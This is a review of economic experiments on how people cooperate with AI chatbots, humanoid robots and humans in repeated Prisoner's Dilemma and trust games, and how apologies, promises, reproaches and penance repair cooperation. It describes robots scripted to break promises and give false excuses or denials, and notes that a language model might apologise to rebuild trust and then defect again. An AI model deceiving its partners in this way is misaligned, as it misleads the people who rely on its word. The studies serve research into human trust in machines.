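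The difference is larger, at 14 points, if we count the rounds in which both players cooperated, but that measure also depends on how the partner plays. If each person cooperated in 80 percent of rounds, whatever their partner did, two people would both cooperate in only 64 percent of rounds, while a person and a machine that always cooperates would both do so in 80 percent. People's own cooperation rate is therefore the better measure of how they treat machines.

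Even the 8-point difference does not isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. The AI cooperated more steadily than people did and wrote long messages about strategy, whereas the typical message between two people was two words long. Participants also had three times as long to chat with the AI in each round, partly to allow for delays in its replies. People cooperated at least about as much with this talkative, cooperative AI as with a human stranger, but they might still have preferred a human who wrote and played the same way.

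Anwar and Georgalos had no silent human pairs, so their experiment cannot show that talk closed a gap between cooperation with humans and cooperation with machines. Cooperation with the silent AI occurred in 49 percent of rounds. If silent human pairs had cooperated in 65 percent, there would have been a large gap, and talk would have closed it, but there would have been no such gap if they had cooperated in 45 percent.

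Dvorak and Fehrler's silent human pairs can't fill this gap because noise made cooperation riskier in their game, where the break-even belief was 40 percent instead of 27. Still, those pairs cooperated in only 26 percent of rounds, which shows that people often defect against silent humans too. Frequent defection against the silent AI is therefore weak evidence of a machine penalty, though Anwar and Georgalos read it as a possible sign of one.

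Two smaller comparisons are consistent with the chatbot experiment. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), Ng had people play six rounds with an AI or human partner who was either cooperative or uncooperative. When the partner proposed cooperating and kept to it, about 60 to 80 percent of participants also proposed, promised and chose cooperation, whether the partner was an AI or a human. People were less likely to make and keep such commitments with an uncooperative AI than with a cooperative one. The study shows that people respond to a machine's promises when its actions match them, but it did not compare talk with silence, so it doesn't show how much the talk contributed.

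Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People are highly cooperative with large language models*, found that communication also raises cooperation with language models in one-shot games. Players cannot retaliate later in a game that ends after one round, so communication must work there by some means other than warning of retaliation, perhaps by making people feel bound by what they have said.

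Still, talking is not enough for a machine to draw as much cooperation as a human. All of Wang and colleagues' agents exchanged messages with participants, but only those with the fair persona matched humans. GPT-5.2 had an advantage over those agents because it stayed with the same partner and could punish a defection in the next round.

### Did people cooperate unconditionally with the AI?

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies participants used. They conclude that people who could chat every round tended to reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI, which, if true, means that people who talk with machines become easy to exploit.

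The method assumes that each person follows one of six strategies and occasionally makes a mistake. It calculates how probable each person's moves would be under each strategy, then finds the mix of strategies that makes everyone's moves most probable. Suppose mistakes happen in 10 percent of rounds, and someone's 30 moves match Tit-for-Tat in 28 rounds and Always Cooperate in 25. Each extra match makes the moves 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as probable, so three extra matches make them 729 times as probable under Tit-for-Tat.

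The table gives the estimated share of participants following each strategy.

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always Cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim Trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds, then cooperate | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

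The disappearance of Always Defect is the most certain result, because someone who always defects stands out from the first round. The other five strategies can be told apart only in rounds after a defection, which made up 16 percent of rounds, or about five per participant, in the group that chatted with the AI every round. The estimated difference in Always Cooperate between AI and human partners is 26 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1 to 52. The difference in Tit-for-Tat is better established, with an interval from 17 to 62 points.

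Anwar and Georgalos warn that their estimates describe play consistent with a strategy and do not cleanly identify the rule a person would follow after a defection. The kind of defection matters as well as the number, because when cooperation with the AI broke down, the participant had nearly always defected first and the AI had retaliated. A participant following Tit-for-Tat would answer that retaliation with another defection. Someone who defected once, accepted the retaliation and went on cooperating would look like an unconditional cooperator who had made one mistake.

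So some of the cooperation that looked unconditional may have been people making amends for their own defection. This cooperation does not show that they would have tolerated an unprovoked defection by the AI, because they almost never faced one.

### What happened after cooperation broke down?

Readers can estimate from the published percentages how many games broke down because the AI defected first. In the remaining breakdowns, either the participant defected first or both players defected in the same round.

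| | No chat | One chat | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% |
| Breakdowns in which the participant defected first | 99.6% | 81.5% | 95.0% |
| Games in which the AI defected first | 1 | About 18 | About 4 |

Only about four games therefore contained both an unprovoked defection by the AI and a chance to discuss it afterwards. That is far too few to show whether a machine can persuade a partner it has defected against to cooperate again. The experiment contains many more cases in which a person defected and the AI responded.

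Without chat, the AI nearly always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. Anwar and Georgalos report that in 59 to 66 percent of cases, it kept defecting until the game ended. They interpret this as unwillingness to forgive, but a Tit-for-Tat player also defects to the end if the other player never returns to cooperation, and an estimated 40 percent of participants without chat always defected. Many games were also too short for a long recovery.

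People punished less, retaliating in 32 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the group, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. With chat every round, they did not punish at all in 67.9 percent of cases. Since the AI so rarely defected first, most of the defections people let pass were probably retaliation for their own. Anwar and Georgalos also report an average punishment of 0.85 rounds with chat every round, but they do not make clear whether this figure is for the AI, the participants or both.

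They see the milder punishment as confirmation that repeated chat helps repair cooperation. The strategy estimates offer some support. In the two groups that chatted with the AI, both in the same laboratory, the estimated share of Grim Trigger was 56 percent with one chat and 12 percent with chat every round (p = 0.005). If the estimates are right, people who could keep talking were much more willing to cooperate again after a defection. But this conclusion also rests on the few rounds that followed a defection, and continued chat barely changed the overall level of cooperation.

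The messages are harder to interpret. Anwar and Georgalos classified each speaker's contribution to each chat, and found forgiveness or repair in 180 of the 1,698 contributions to the every-round chats with the AI. The AI wrote about 159 of these and the participants about 21. In 138 cases, the statement followed a breakdown and the researchers could check the speaker's next move. The speaker cooperated on that move in 49.3 percent of these cases.

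That figure describes the move of the player who offered to make peace, usually the AI, so it does not show that half of the partners returned to cooperation. Nor does it show that half of the promises were broken. The speaker typically announced one more round of defection, followed by a return to cooperation if the partner cooperated, so a speaker who defected in the next round was often following the announced plan.

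Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants' threats were largely bluff, but their evidence comes mostly from threats the AI made. They report that players carried out threats to punish only half of the time, in 108 cases where the partner had just defected. Participants made only about 14 of the roughly 558 threats in these chats, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must have been threats by the AI. Some of the AI's threats may not have been bluffs, because a threat written after one defection can be a warning about the next defection.

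According to the researchers' classification, none of the human pairs' 932 contributions contained a threat, a conditional offer or a statement of forgiveness, although 28.5 percent of the pairs' rounds came after a defection. With 40 seconds to chat, people mostly announced what they would choose next or proposed cooperating. Such a proposal may be enough to repair cooperation between two people, but the reported results don't show how often cooperation returned after one.

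We also can't infer the effect of repair messages from what happened next. In the every-round chats with the AI, cooperation followed 58 percent of repair statements, compared with 89 percent of other contributions. This is probably because players offer to make peace when cooperation has already failed, rather than because the offers damage cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos did not assign these messages at random, so there is no matching set of breakdowns in which the AI made the same moves but offered no repair.

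## When does an apology or promise work after a defection?

If apologies always worked, players would earn more by defecting and apologising than by cooperating. In the game with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0 points and a continuation probability of 0.8, a player whose partner accepts an apology at once can expect 157 points from defecting once, compared with 150 from steady cooperation. A player who defected and apologised in every round could expect 185, the same as a player exploiting a partner who never retaliates.

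The offender's total falls to 133 if the partner first insists on a penance, a round in which the offender cooperates and the partner defects. The offender accepts a loss of 24 points to make amends, which is more than three times what the defection gained. Demanding a penance after three in ten defections is just enough to make defecting a losing choice.

Penance can also reveal what the offender intends. Suppose the two players are stuck in mutual defection, which is worth 85 points to each, and the offender plans to win back the partner's trust, exploit it once and then defect for good. If an apology is enough to win the partner back, this plan earns 105 points. If the offender must first be exploited for one round, it earns 0.8 × 105 = 84, slightly less than the 85 from continued mutual defection. An offender who means to cooperate gains either way, earning 150 points if an apology is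 enough and 120 if penance comes first. With these payoffs, an apology alone doesn't deter an offender who plans to cheat, but requiring penance is just enough to do so.

People still have reasons to respond to words alone. An injured player needs only 27 percent confidence in the partner to make cooperating worthwhile, so an apology can be worth acting on even if most apologies are insincere. Many people also dislike lying, which makes offenders who meant no harm more likely to apologise than those who did. The injured player can also accept most apologies without giving the partner a reason to defect. If the injured player defects permanently after rejecting an apology, the offender ends up with 105 points. With that threat in place, the injured player could accept six apologies in seven and the offender would still not quite gain by defecting.

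### Does penance work better than talk?

Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, compared an apology alone with an apology plus penance in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the 225 students played throughout with the same partner, a program they believed was another student. The program copied the student's moves for the first 5 or 15 rounds, by which time nearly everyone was cooperating, and then began to defect. After several rounds, it apologised and suggested that they both go back to cooperating. Some students received only this message, while others were also offered one or two rounds in which they could exploit the partner. The researchers then announced that five rounds remained and counted how often the students cooperated in them. Each point raised a student's chance of winning $10.

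| What came with the apology | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Cooperated in the final round | Never cooperated in the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.2 | 24% | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.5 | 36% | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.3 | 47% | 15% |

Penance clearly worked better than words alone, but two rounds of it worked no better than one. Bottom and colleagues conclude that words also helped, because many students who received only words cooperated near the known end of the game, when standard theory predicts no cooperation. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. People often cooperate near the end of a game anyway, and no group had a partner that stayed silent, so the experiment can't show how much an apology helps compared with saying nothing.

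The payoffs also make it doubtful that penance worked by screening out cheats. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3.6 points and mutual defection 0.03, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 4 and left the cooperator with nothing. An offender stuck in mutual defection therefore gave up only 0.03 points by cooperating for a round while the student defected, and a cheat could easily have done the same. The students may have responded to receiving 4 points, or to seeing the partner do what it had offered to do.

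The wording of an offer also mattered. In a fourth version, the apology ended with the question "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" Of the 43 students who received it, 26 asked for nothing, and all 43 together cooperated in only about 1.9 of the last five rounds on average. Bottom and colleagues suspected that the question put the burden of repair on the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and changed it to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" These students cooperated in an average of 3.9 of the last five rounds, and every one of them cooperated at least once. Because they were not part of the original random assignment, the size of this difference is less certain than the figures in the table.

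An apology can work better than compensation. *On the Acceptance of Apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2010) describes a field experiment by Abeler and colleagues in which customers forgave more often after an emailed apology than after an offer of money. This result may not carry over to repeated games, because a player who cooperates again risks a second loss, while a customer who forgives may risk very little.

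### Was it an accident?

A victim can learn something from an apology if the defection might have been a mistake. Fischbacher and Utikal created this uncertainty in a laboratory game. The first player received a quiz question, and answering it correctly took 40 points from the first player and gave the second 120. The second player then received a question, and a correct answer took 40 points from the second player and gave the first 120. If the first player answered correctly and the second did not, the first lost points and could not tell whether the second didn't know the answer or had chosen to keep the points. The second player could then write a message, and the first could pay to deduct points from the second. Everyone played ten rounds for money, with a new human partner each time.

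After such a wrong answer, 48 percent of victims punished a partner who apologised and 65 percent punished one who stayed silent. In a version of the game without messages, 52 percent punished, so apologising barely changed the risk of punishment, while staying silent when an apology was possible raised it. Among victims who punished, an apology did not change how many points they took away.

Many of these apologies were self-interested. Offenders apologised after 41 percent of wrong answers when the victim could punish them, and after 9 percent when the victim could not. Fischbacher and Utikal calculate that a selfish second player did best by answering wrongly on purpose and then apologising, which is the abuse that the 157-point calculation predicts. Victims may have some defence against it, since Utikal (2013), in *I am sorry*, found that people were more likely to forgive after an honest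 apology than after a fake one.

Fischbacher and Utikal also ran the game without the quiz, so that every harmful choice was plainly deliberate. Victims punished 71 percent of offenders who apologised and 57 percent of those who said nothing. The paper concludes that an apology backfires after intentional harm, but the percentages imply only about seven apologies, five of which were punished. Its regression estimate of the difference, 14 percentage points with a standard error of 13, is compatible with no effect. The paper also cites some support from an experiment by Skarlicki and colleagues, in which people rejected unfair offers more often when an apology came with them. It seems safe to say that a bare apology does little for an obviously deliberate offender, but whether it makes things worse is less certain.

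These results concern punishment by a stranger, whereas *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) examines whether cooperation returns. In the study, 312 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, keeping the same human partner within each game. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. One move in eight came out as its opposite by accident. In some sessions, players sent a message with every move stating which move they had intended. A player who sent "I chose to cooperate" with an apparent defection was therefore claiming that the defection was an accident.

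The researchers used two sets of payoffs, in which cooperating gave the partner either 2 or 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up. At 1.5 times, simple strategies such as Grim Trigger could not sustain cooperation when intended moves failed this often.

| | Cooperation worth twice its cost | Cooperation worth 1.5 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation without messages | 47% | 39% |
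| First-round cooperation with messages | 60% | 28% |
| Claims of an accident that were true | 24% | 8% |
| Claims of an accident that the partner answered with cooperation | 33% | 14% |

Most of these excuses were lies, but people accepted a third of them when cooperation was well rewarded. When rewards were lower, people lied more and forgave less, and messages may have reduced cooperation, although the fall from 39 to 28 percent was only marginally significant (p = 0.063). Messages seem to help only when players already have good reason to cooperate.

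People are also much less forgiving when a partner claims an accident twice in a row. In the game with the higher rewards, people forgave 52 percent of claimed accidents by a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, but only 16 percent by a partner who had just made the same claim. When a partner who had previously cooperated defected and openly said so, people cooperated 29 percent of the time. A first claim of an accident therefore seems to have raised forgiveness by about 23 percentage points compared with admitting the defection. Players chose their own messages, so this comparison is not randomised, but the person deciding whether to forgive could see only the messages and moves.

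Bottom and colleagues tested denial and admission more directly. Soon after its first defection, the program sent half of the students a denial that blamed the experimenter for taking the wrong card. It sent the other half an admission that it had meant to defect and was trying to do a little better for itself. Among students who later received a fixed offer or words alone, the choice of message made no overall difference. Among those who received the open question, admission was followed by more cooperation than denial when the players had cooperated for only 5 rounds before the defection (3.6 cooperative choices out of five, against 2.3). After 15 rounds of cooperation, denial did somewhat better, but the researchers do not treat that difference as significant. Each of these groups had about 20 students.

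Students were also angrier when the partner defected after a longer relationship. Forty percent of those whose partner defected after 15 rounds made disparaging remarks, compared with 25 percent of those whose partner defected after 5. Thirteen students in the longer games accused the partner of lying, compared with three in the shorter ones. A long record of cooperation may make an excuse easier to believe, but it also gives the victim more reason to feel betrayed.

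### Promises, and promises from a liar

A promise is about the next move, which is what a wary partner most needs to know. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the effect of a promise from that of an apology, and included groups that received neither. Its 262 participants, most of them aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with what they believed was the same human partner. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner's moves were scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Each participant was paid for one round drawn at random.

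Before the third round, some participants received a written promise to return $9 every time. Others received an apology, both messages or neither. The promise raised the chance of passing the money in that round by 58 percentage points compared with no message. The apology raised it by 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The promise mainly sped up the recovery of trust. Its advantage shrank to 35 points in the fourth round, 15 in the fifth and 7 in the sixth, as people who had received no message also came to trust a partner who kept returning $9. A partner who has reformed can therefore eventually restore trust through consistent good behaviour alone. But the experiment made that behaviour unusually easy to see, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they had kept their money. Outside the experiment, someone who stops dealing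 with an untrustworthy supplier may never find out that the supplier has improved.

The promise had little effect on participants whose partner had already lied to them. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants received messages in which their partner promised to return $12, and the partner then broke those promises. For this group, the later promise to return $9 raised trust in the third round by only about 7 points. In the researchers' model, among participants who received no later message, having been lied to lowered the long-run chance of passing the money by an estimated 37 points, even though the partner had become perfectly reliable.

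The finding that the apology failed warrants more caution. The apology expressed regret and self-blame but offered no explanation, compensation or commitment for the future. A fuller apology might have worked better, though one that included a commitment would partly be a promise. Schweitzer and colleagues also collected data at a different time for the two groups that received an apology but no promise.

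The game also gave participants no way to exploit their partner, so a promise only had to overcome their fear of losing money. It might have much less effect on someone who expects a machine to cooperate and plans to exploit it.

### Which words suit which defection?

People use "apology" for several kinds of message that serve different purposes. The table shows four kinds of verbal repair and the situation in which each is most likely to work.

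| Kind of repair | Who speaks | Defection it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology for a mistake | The defector | One that could have been an accident | Easy to fake, and hard to believe twice |
| Admission of intent | The defector | A deliberate one that the victim can recognise as deliberate | Confirms the bad news unless a promise or penance follows |
| Reproach | The injured player | A deliberate one by someone who may feel guilty or fear retaliation | Gives a defector who feels neither no reason to change |
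| Proposal to cooperate | Either player | Mutual defection, or a quarrel in which it is unclear who started it | Needs some confidence that the other will go along |

If a supplier's software agent misreads a delivery date, it should say so, because the buyer may otherwise think the error was a trick. If the agent withheld the date to get a better price, calling it a mistake would be a lie, and a buyer who found out could stop believing its later promises. Admitting what it did avoids that risk, but the buyer still needs to hear or see why next quarter will be different.

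A promise is a one-sided proposal to cooperate. It makes sense after either a deliberate defection or mutual defection, and Schweitzer and colleagues' results are the best evidence that it can work. Proposals that both sides cooperate also have some support. Bottom and colleagues cite experiments by Lindskold and colleagues in which cooperative messages, conciliatory moves and measured retaliation together improved relationships that threats and insults had damaged. Those experiments do not show what effect the messages would have had without the moves. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2's offers to make peace were mostly proposals of this kind, since the human player had usually defected first.

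None of the human experiments described here compared a reproach with silence, but an experiment in Milan tested a humanoid robot's spoken reaction after a defection.

### Apologies from machines

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 participants each played ten rounds of a competitive shooting game against the same small humanoid robot, a NAO. Occasionally, a player could choose between a bonus that earned points and one that froze the opponent for 15 seconds. The robot promised not to freeze the participant, but froze them anyway in the third round. It then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button.

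The researchers recorded whether participants froze the robot at their first opportunity, in the next round.

| | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had said it was a mistake | 14% | 29% |
| Robot had celebrated | 30% | 60% |

Overall, people retaliated about half as often after an apology as after a denial (22 against 44 percent), and about half as often after a claimed mistake as after a celebration (21 against 45 percent). Retaliating usually meant giving up points, since the other bonus earned participants about 90 on average and freezing the robot about 58. But the researchers paid participants in cash and describe no link between the payment and the points.

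The denial that followed the celebration was also absurd, because the robot had just gloated about what it denied doing, so people's retaliation is weak evidence of how they would react to a plausible denial. Both apologies, but neither denial, ended with an assurance that it would not happen again. A promise had a large effect in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, so this assurance could account for much of the difference. The robot study also had no condition in which the robot stayed silent, so we can't tell whether the apology calmed people down or the denial provoked them.

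The trust ratings that participants gave after the game did not fully match how they had played. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the robot more if it had apologised for a mistake (3.5) than if it had denied one (2.7) or apologised for a deliberate act (2.9). After a deliberate act, an apology did not produce significantly more trust than a denial, even though people had retaliated less after the apology. Trust ratings alone would have missed that difference, which is a reason to be careful with the many robot studies that measure only trust.

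Whether a robot's words repair trust may also depend on the listener. In *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), a robot violated the trust of 100 participants three times and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. The participants' attitudes affected how well these responses worked, especially promises. If that holds more widely, studies with different kinds of participants could get different results for the same apology.

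Esterwood and Robert examined the same four responses in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, a 2023 study of repeated violations. According to the University of Michigan, none of the responses fully restored trust after three violations. Participants judged how trustworthy the robot was, but did not choose whether to cooperate with it for money. The result fits the pattern in Arechar and colleagues' game, where people became much less forgiving of a second excuse. It does not show that machines get fewer chances than humans, which would require a comparison with a human partner who failed and apologised in the same way.

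None of these robots offered penance, and it is hard to predict how people would respond if a machine did. A round of free exploitation is worth as much to the recipient whether a person or a machine offers it. But if nobody receives the machine's earnings, its loss is not a sacrifice, and people who see it that way may not treat the offer as a sign of good faith. If Bottom and colleagues' students responded to the gift itself rather than the sacrifice, penance from a machine could still work. The machine's developer could easily test whether the sacrifice matters by telling some participants that a person bears the loss.

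Researchers have also begun to study apologies by language models. *From Apology to Action* cites a study by Turel and Cui that compared how much people relied on AI and on humans after each apologized for an error. Such errors resemble honest mistakes, in which the speaker gains nothing from the harm. Someone an agent has just exploited has to judge its motives as well as its competence, so an apology that restores reliance on an AI adviser might not restore cooperation with an AI opponent.

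*From Apology to Action* also points out that a language model may say it is apologising to repair trust and still defect. If the model will meet the same person again, its apology would then become a broken promise. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, breaking a promise made later promises nearly worthless.

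## Does a spoken reaction after defection win people back to a humanoid robot?

After a defection, people are more likely to cooperate with a humanoid robot if it comments on what happened. In an experiment in Milan, 63 percent of students cooperated with a robot that had just apologised, reproached them or proposed cooperating, compared with 38 percent when the robot said nothing. The same words also increased cooperation with human partners, and students probably still cooperated less with a speaking robot than with a speaking human.

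Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021) describe the experiment in a working paper, *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*. The experiment has two advantages over Sebo and colleagues' study of a robot that broke its promise. Some of the robots stayed silent, so the effect of speaking could be measured, and the students' earnings depended on their choices. The journal version, *If it looks like a human and speaks like a human* (Maggioni and Rossignoli, 2023), draws the same three conclusions. Students cooperated less with robots than with humans, they cooperated more after a spoken reaction, and the effect of the reaction did not depend on whether the partner was a robot or a human.

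### An online round, then a meeting

The researchers emailed 23,552 first- and second-year students at the Catholic University's Milan campus. Those who agreed filled in a questionnaire and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma online. They knew their partner could be human or artificial, but not which. Each player began with €3 and could either keep it or transfer it to the partner, who would receive double. The table gives the student's earnings first.

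| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | €6, €6 | €0, €9 |
| Student defects | €9, €0 | €3, €3 |

Cooperating costs a player €3 and gives the other player €6, whatever the other player does. A student who becomes more confident in a partner who defected therefore has no added financial reason to cooperate, unless more rounds may follow.

Students learned the result only when they came to the laboratory, about a week later on average. There, 541 of them met the partner they had supposedly played online. The partner, assigned at random, was either a PhD student trained for the role or a NAO, the small humanoid robot that Sebo and colleagues also used. The partner greeted the student and gave a short introduction, and then a screen showed what each had chosen.

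The researchers set the partners to cooperate half the time in the online round, about the average in earlier experiments with Italian participants, so the two kinds of partner had the same record apart from chance. Students made their first move before they knew which kind of partner they had, so the robot's label could not have affected it. The first round is therefore a useful check that the groups were similar. Experiments that reveal the machine at the start lack this check.

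In 198 cases both players had cooperated, and the partner made no comment. In the other 343, a computer randomly chose whether the partner would react aloud or say nothing. The computer then offered most students a second round with the same partner, and 305 of the 343 students played it. The main results come from those 305.

### Three scripts for three situations

What the partner said depended on who had defected. The table's last column counts everyone in each situation who played the second round, including those whose partner stayed silent.

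| Online round | What a speaking partner said | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Only the partner defected | Apology: it had meant to cooperate but pressed the wrong key, was very sorry and would be more careful next time | 207 |
| Only the student defected | Reproach: it was upset, because both could have had €6, but the student had exploited its goodwill and left it with nothing | 53 |
| Both defected | Regret: it was a pity, because both could have had €6, so why not cooperate in the next round? | 45 |

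About two-thirds of the students were in the situation that called for an apology, so the overall result mostly shows how people respond to that script. The situation favoured an apology because the partner had defected only once and claimed it was an accident, and Arechar and colleagues found people relatively willing to forgive in such cases. Besides apologising, the script gives an excuse and promises greater care. The excuse was untrue for robots and PhD students alike, because the researchers had controlled the online moves, but participants had no way to know that.

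There is less guidance from other experiments on the reproach than on any other script, and few students were eligible to hear it. Fifty-three students defected while their partner cooperated, and only 25 of them faced a robot. If half of those 25 heard the reproach, the evidence on reproaches from robots comes from about a dozen people. Even with human and robot partners combined, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the reproach changed cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points.

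Maggioni and Rossignoli report that all three scripts had a positive effect, but acknowledge that the groups are too small for separate analyses. Averaging the scripts also mixes students harmed by a defection with students who had gained by defecting. The average would not show whether a robot was good at getting one group to cooperate but bad at it with the other, which might be the case.

### How many students cooperated in the second round?

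| Partner | Stayed silent | Spoke | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 38.0% (27 of 71) | 63.0% (51 of 81) | 25 points |
| Human | 55.8% (43 of 77) | 73.7% (56 of 76) | 18 points |

Speaking probably helped both kinds of partner, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. From these counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect is about 10 to 40 points for the robot's words and about 3 to 33 points for the human's.

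The researchers then estimated the effects with logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no choices. It uses odds, which here are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. With a silent human, 43 students cooperated and 34 defected, so the odds were 43/34, or about 1.26. The model multiplies these odds by one factor if the partner is a robot and by another if the partner speaks. If both are true, it also multiplies them by a third factor, called the interaction, which allows speech to have a different effect when it comes from a robot.

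The published estimates multiply the odds of cooperation by 0.51 for a robot and by 2.3 for speech. The interaction factor is 1.12, close to 1, which would mean that speech multiplies the odds equally for humans and robots. Applying these factors to the silent human's rate gives a predicted chance of cooperation of about 75 percent for the speaking human, 39 percent for the silent robot and 63 percent for the speaking robot. These predictions differ slightly from the table because the model also adjusts for the year, the day of the experiment and the order in which the instructions presented the possible outcomes.

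The working paper also converts the estimates into percentage points.

| Estimate | Main model | Standard error | Also adjusting for the student's first choice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instead of human, both silent | −16.5 | 8.6 | −18.4 | 8.9 |
| Speech instead of silence, human partner | +20.4 | 8.8 | +22.3 | 9.1 |
| Extra effect of speech from a robot (the interaction) | +2.8 | 12.2 | −0.4 | 12.7 |

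The effect of speech persisted in several checks. Women made up 77 percent of the students who heard the robot speak and 58 percent of those who met a silent robot, but adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the results. Excluding students of economics, management and finance raised the estimated effect of a human partner's speech to 26 points. The effect did not differ detectably between male and female human partners.

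### Did speech remove the difference between robot and human?

Maggioni and Rossignoli write that the ability to react in words "eliminates any previous differential cooperative attitudes" towards robots and humans. They also conclude that speech has the same effect with both kinds of partner, a conclusion repeated in the highlights published with *If it looks like a human and speaks like a human*. But these claims can't both be true if people cooperate less with the robot to begin with. If words add 20 points to cooperation with humans and robots alike, a 17-point gap between them remains.

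To close the gap, speech would have to help the robot around 16.5 points more than it helps the human, which is about how far the robot was behind when both were silent. The estimate of this difference, the interaction, is +2.8 points, with a standard error of 12.2 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −21 to +27. The data are therefore consistent with speech closing the whole gap, though they fit an unchanged gap rather better, and they do not rule out speech doubling it.

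The claim that speech eliminates the gap between robot and human partners seems to come from comparing two significance tests. The gap was statistically significant with silent partners but not with speaking partners, where it was 11 points, with an interval from about −4 to 25. A gap that isn't significant may still exist, so testing the claim requires comparing the two gaps directly. They differ by 7 points, with an interval from about −14 to 29.

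The gap after speech also depends on how the researchers calculated it. The next table shows how many points lower cooperation was with the robot.

| Calculation | Both partners silent | Both partners speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in percentages | 18 | 11 |
| Regression on all 305 students | 17 | 14 |
| The same, adjusting for the first choice | 18 | 19 |
| Separate regressions for silent and speaking partners | 18 | 11 |
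| The same, adjusting for the first choice | 18 | 17 |

Adjusting for the first choice matters because 74 percent of the students who heard the robot speak had cooperated in the online round, compared with 64 percent of those who later heard a human speak. Both groups made that choice without knowing their partner, so the difference was due to chance, and it made the speaking robot look better than it should. In the separate regressions with this adjustment, the gap after speech is 17 points and just reaches the usual 5 percent level of significance (p = 0.047). The nearly identical gap with silent partners just misses it (p = 0.065). If significance alone decided whether a gap exists, these results would mean that speech creates the gap rather than eliminates it.

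Most likely, students penalised the robot whether or not it spoke, and speech raised cooperation with both partners by similar amounts. A larger experiment could overturn this conclusion. If speech did remove a gap of 16.5 points, then to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 1,300 students in the second round, more than four times as many as in Milan.

### Was cooperation restored?

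People cooperated more when the robot spoke than when it stayed silent, so in one sense speech "restores" cooperation. We can compare the second round with the online round to judge whether cooperation returned to its earlier level.

| Partner | Cooperated online | Cooperated in the second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, silent | 65.0% | 38.0% | −27 points |
| Robot, speaking | 73.6% | 63.0% | −11 points |
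| Human, silent | 66.3% | 55.8% | −10 points |
| Human, speaking | 64.0% | 73.7% | +10 points |

Cooperation with the robot still fell when it spoke, but by less than without speech. With a human who spoke, cooperation rose above its online level. Measured by the change in cooperation, the benefit of speech was about 16 percentage points with the robot and 20 with the human. Comparing only the second-round percentages reverses the order, with a benefit of 25 points for the robot and 18 for the human. The data are too uncertain to establish which partner gained more from speaking.

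The first column also includes 38 students who did not play the second round. This is less of a problem because only ten of them declined an offer to play on, while the other 28 did not receive one. The published totals also limit how much these students could have changed the result. In the case least favourable to speech, all ten students who left the speaking-robot group had defected online and all nine who left the silent-robot group had cooperated. Cooperation among the rest would then have fallen by about 20 points with the speaking robot and about 23 points with the silent one, so the fall would still have been slightly smaller after speech.

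A bigger difficulty is that students played the online round with an anonymous partner who might have been human and met the robot in person a week later, so the online round does not measure how they would have treated this robot before it defected. The fall of 27 points with the silent robot therefore reflects at least two things, the bad result and learning that the partner was a machine. Separating them would require a group of students who met the robot before the first round. The 198 pairs that had cooperated online could help a little, because they show how people treat the robot when nothing has gone wrong, but Maggioni and Rossignoli left them out of the main analysis.

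The speaking robot reached the level of a silent human partner, with 63 percent against 56. But a fair comparison gives both partners the same words, and there the robot was 11 points behind the human. The gap was larger after adjusting for the first choice.

Money may explain part of the gap. The working paper does not say whether anyone received the robot's earnings, a factor that made a large difference in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. A robot's complaint that it "got nothing" may have little effect on someone who assumes it could not have used the money.

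### One more round, with an uncertain future

The experiment measured only one choice after the robot spoke, so it does not show whether students kept cooperating, or how they would have reacted if the robot had apologised and then defected again. A few students played a third round, but the researchers did not analyse it. They included it only so that students who talked to one another would not be sure how many rounds to expect.

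That uncertainty makes the second round hard to classify. The chance of being offered a third was 15 percent. With these payoffs, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate, even with a partner who follows Grim Trigger, only if the chance of another round is at least (9 − 6) / (9 − 3), or 50 percent. A student who knew the true figure and cared only about money should therefore have defected, whatever the partner said.

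The students did not know how many rounds they would play, only that they might be invited to play one or more further rounds. Some may have thought the second round was the last and cooperated out of kindness or obligation, while others may have expected a longer game and cooperated to get it off to a good start. The robot's words could have affected either motive, and the researchers did not ask students how many rounds they expected.

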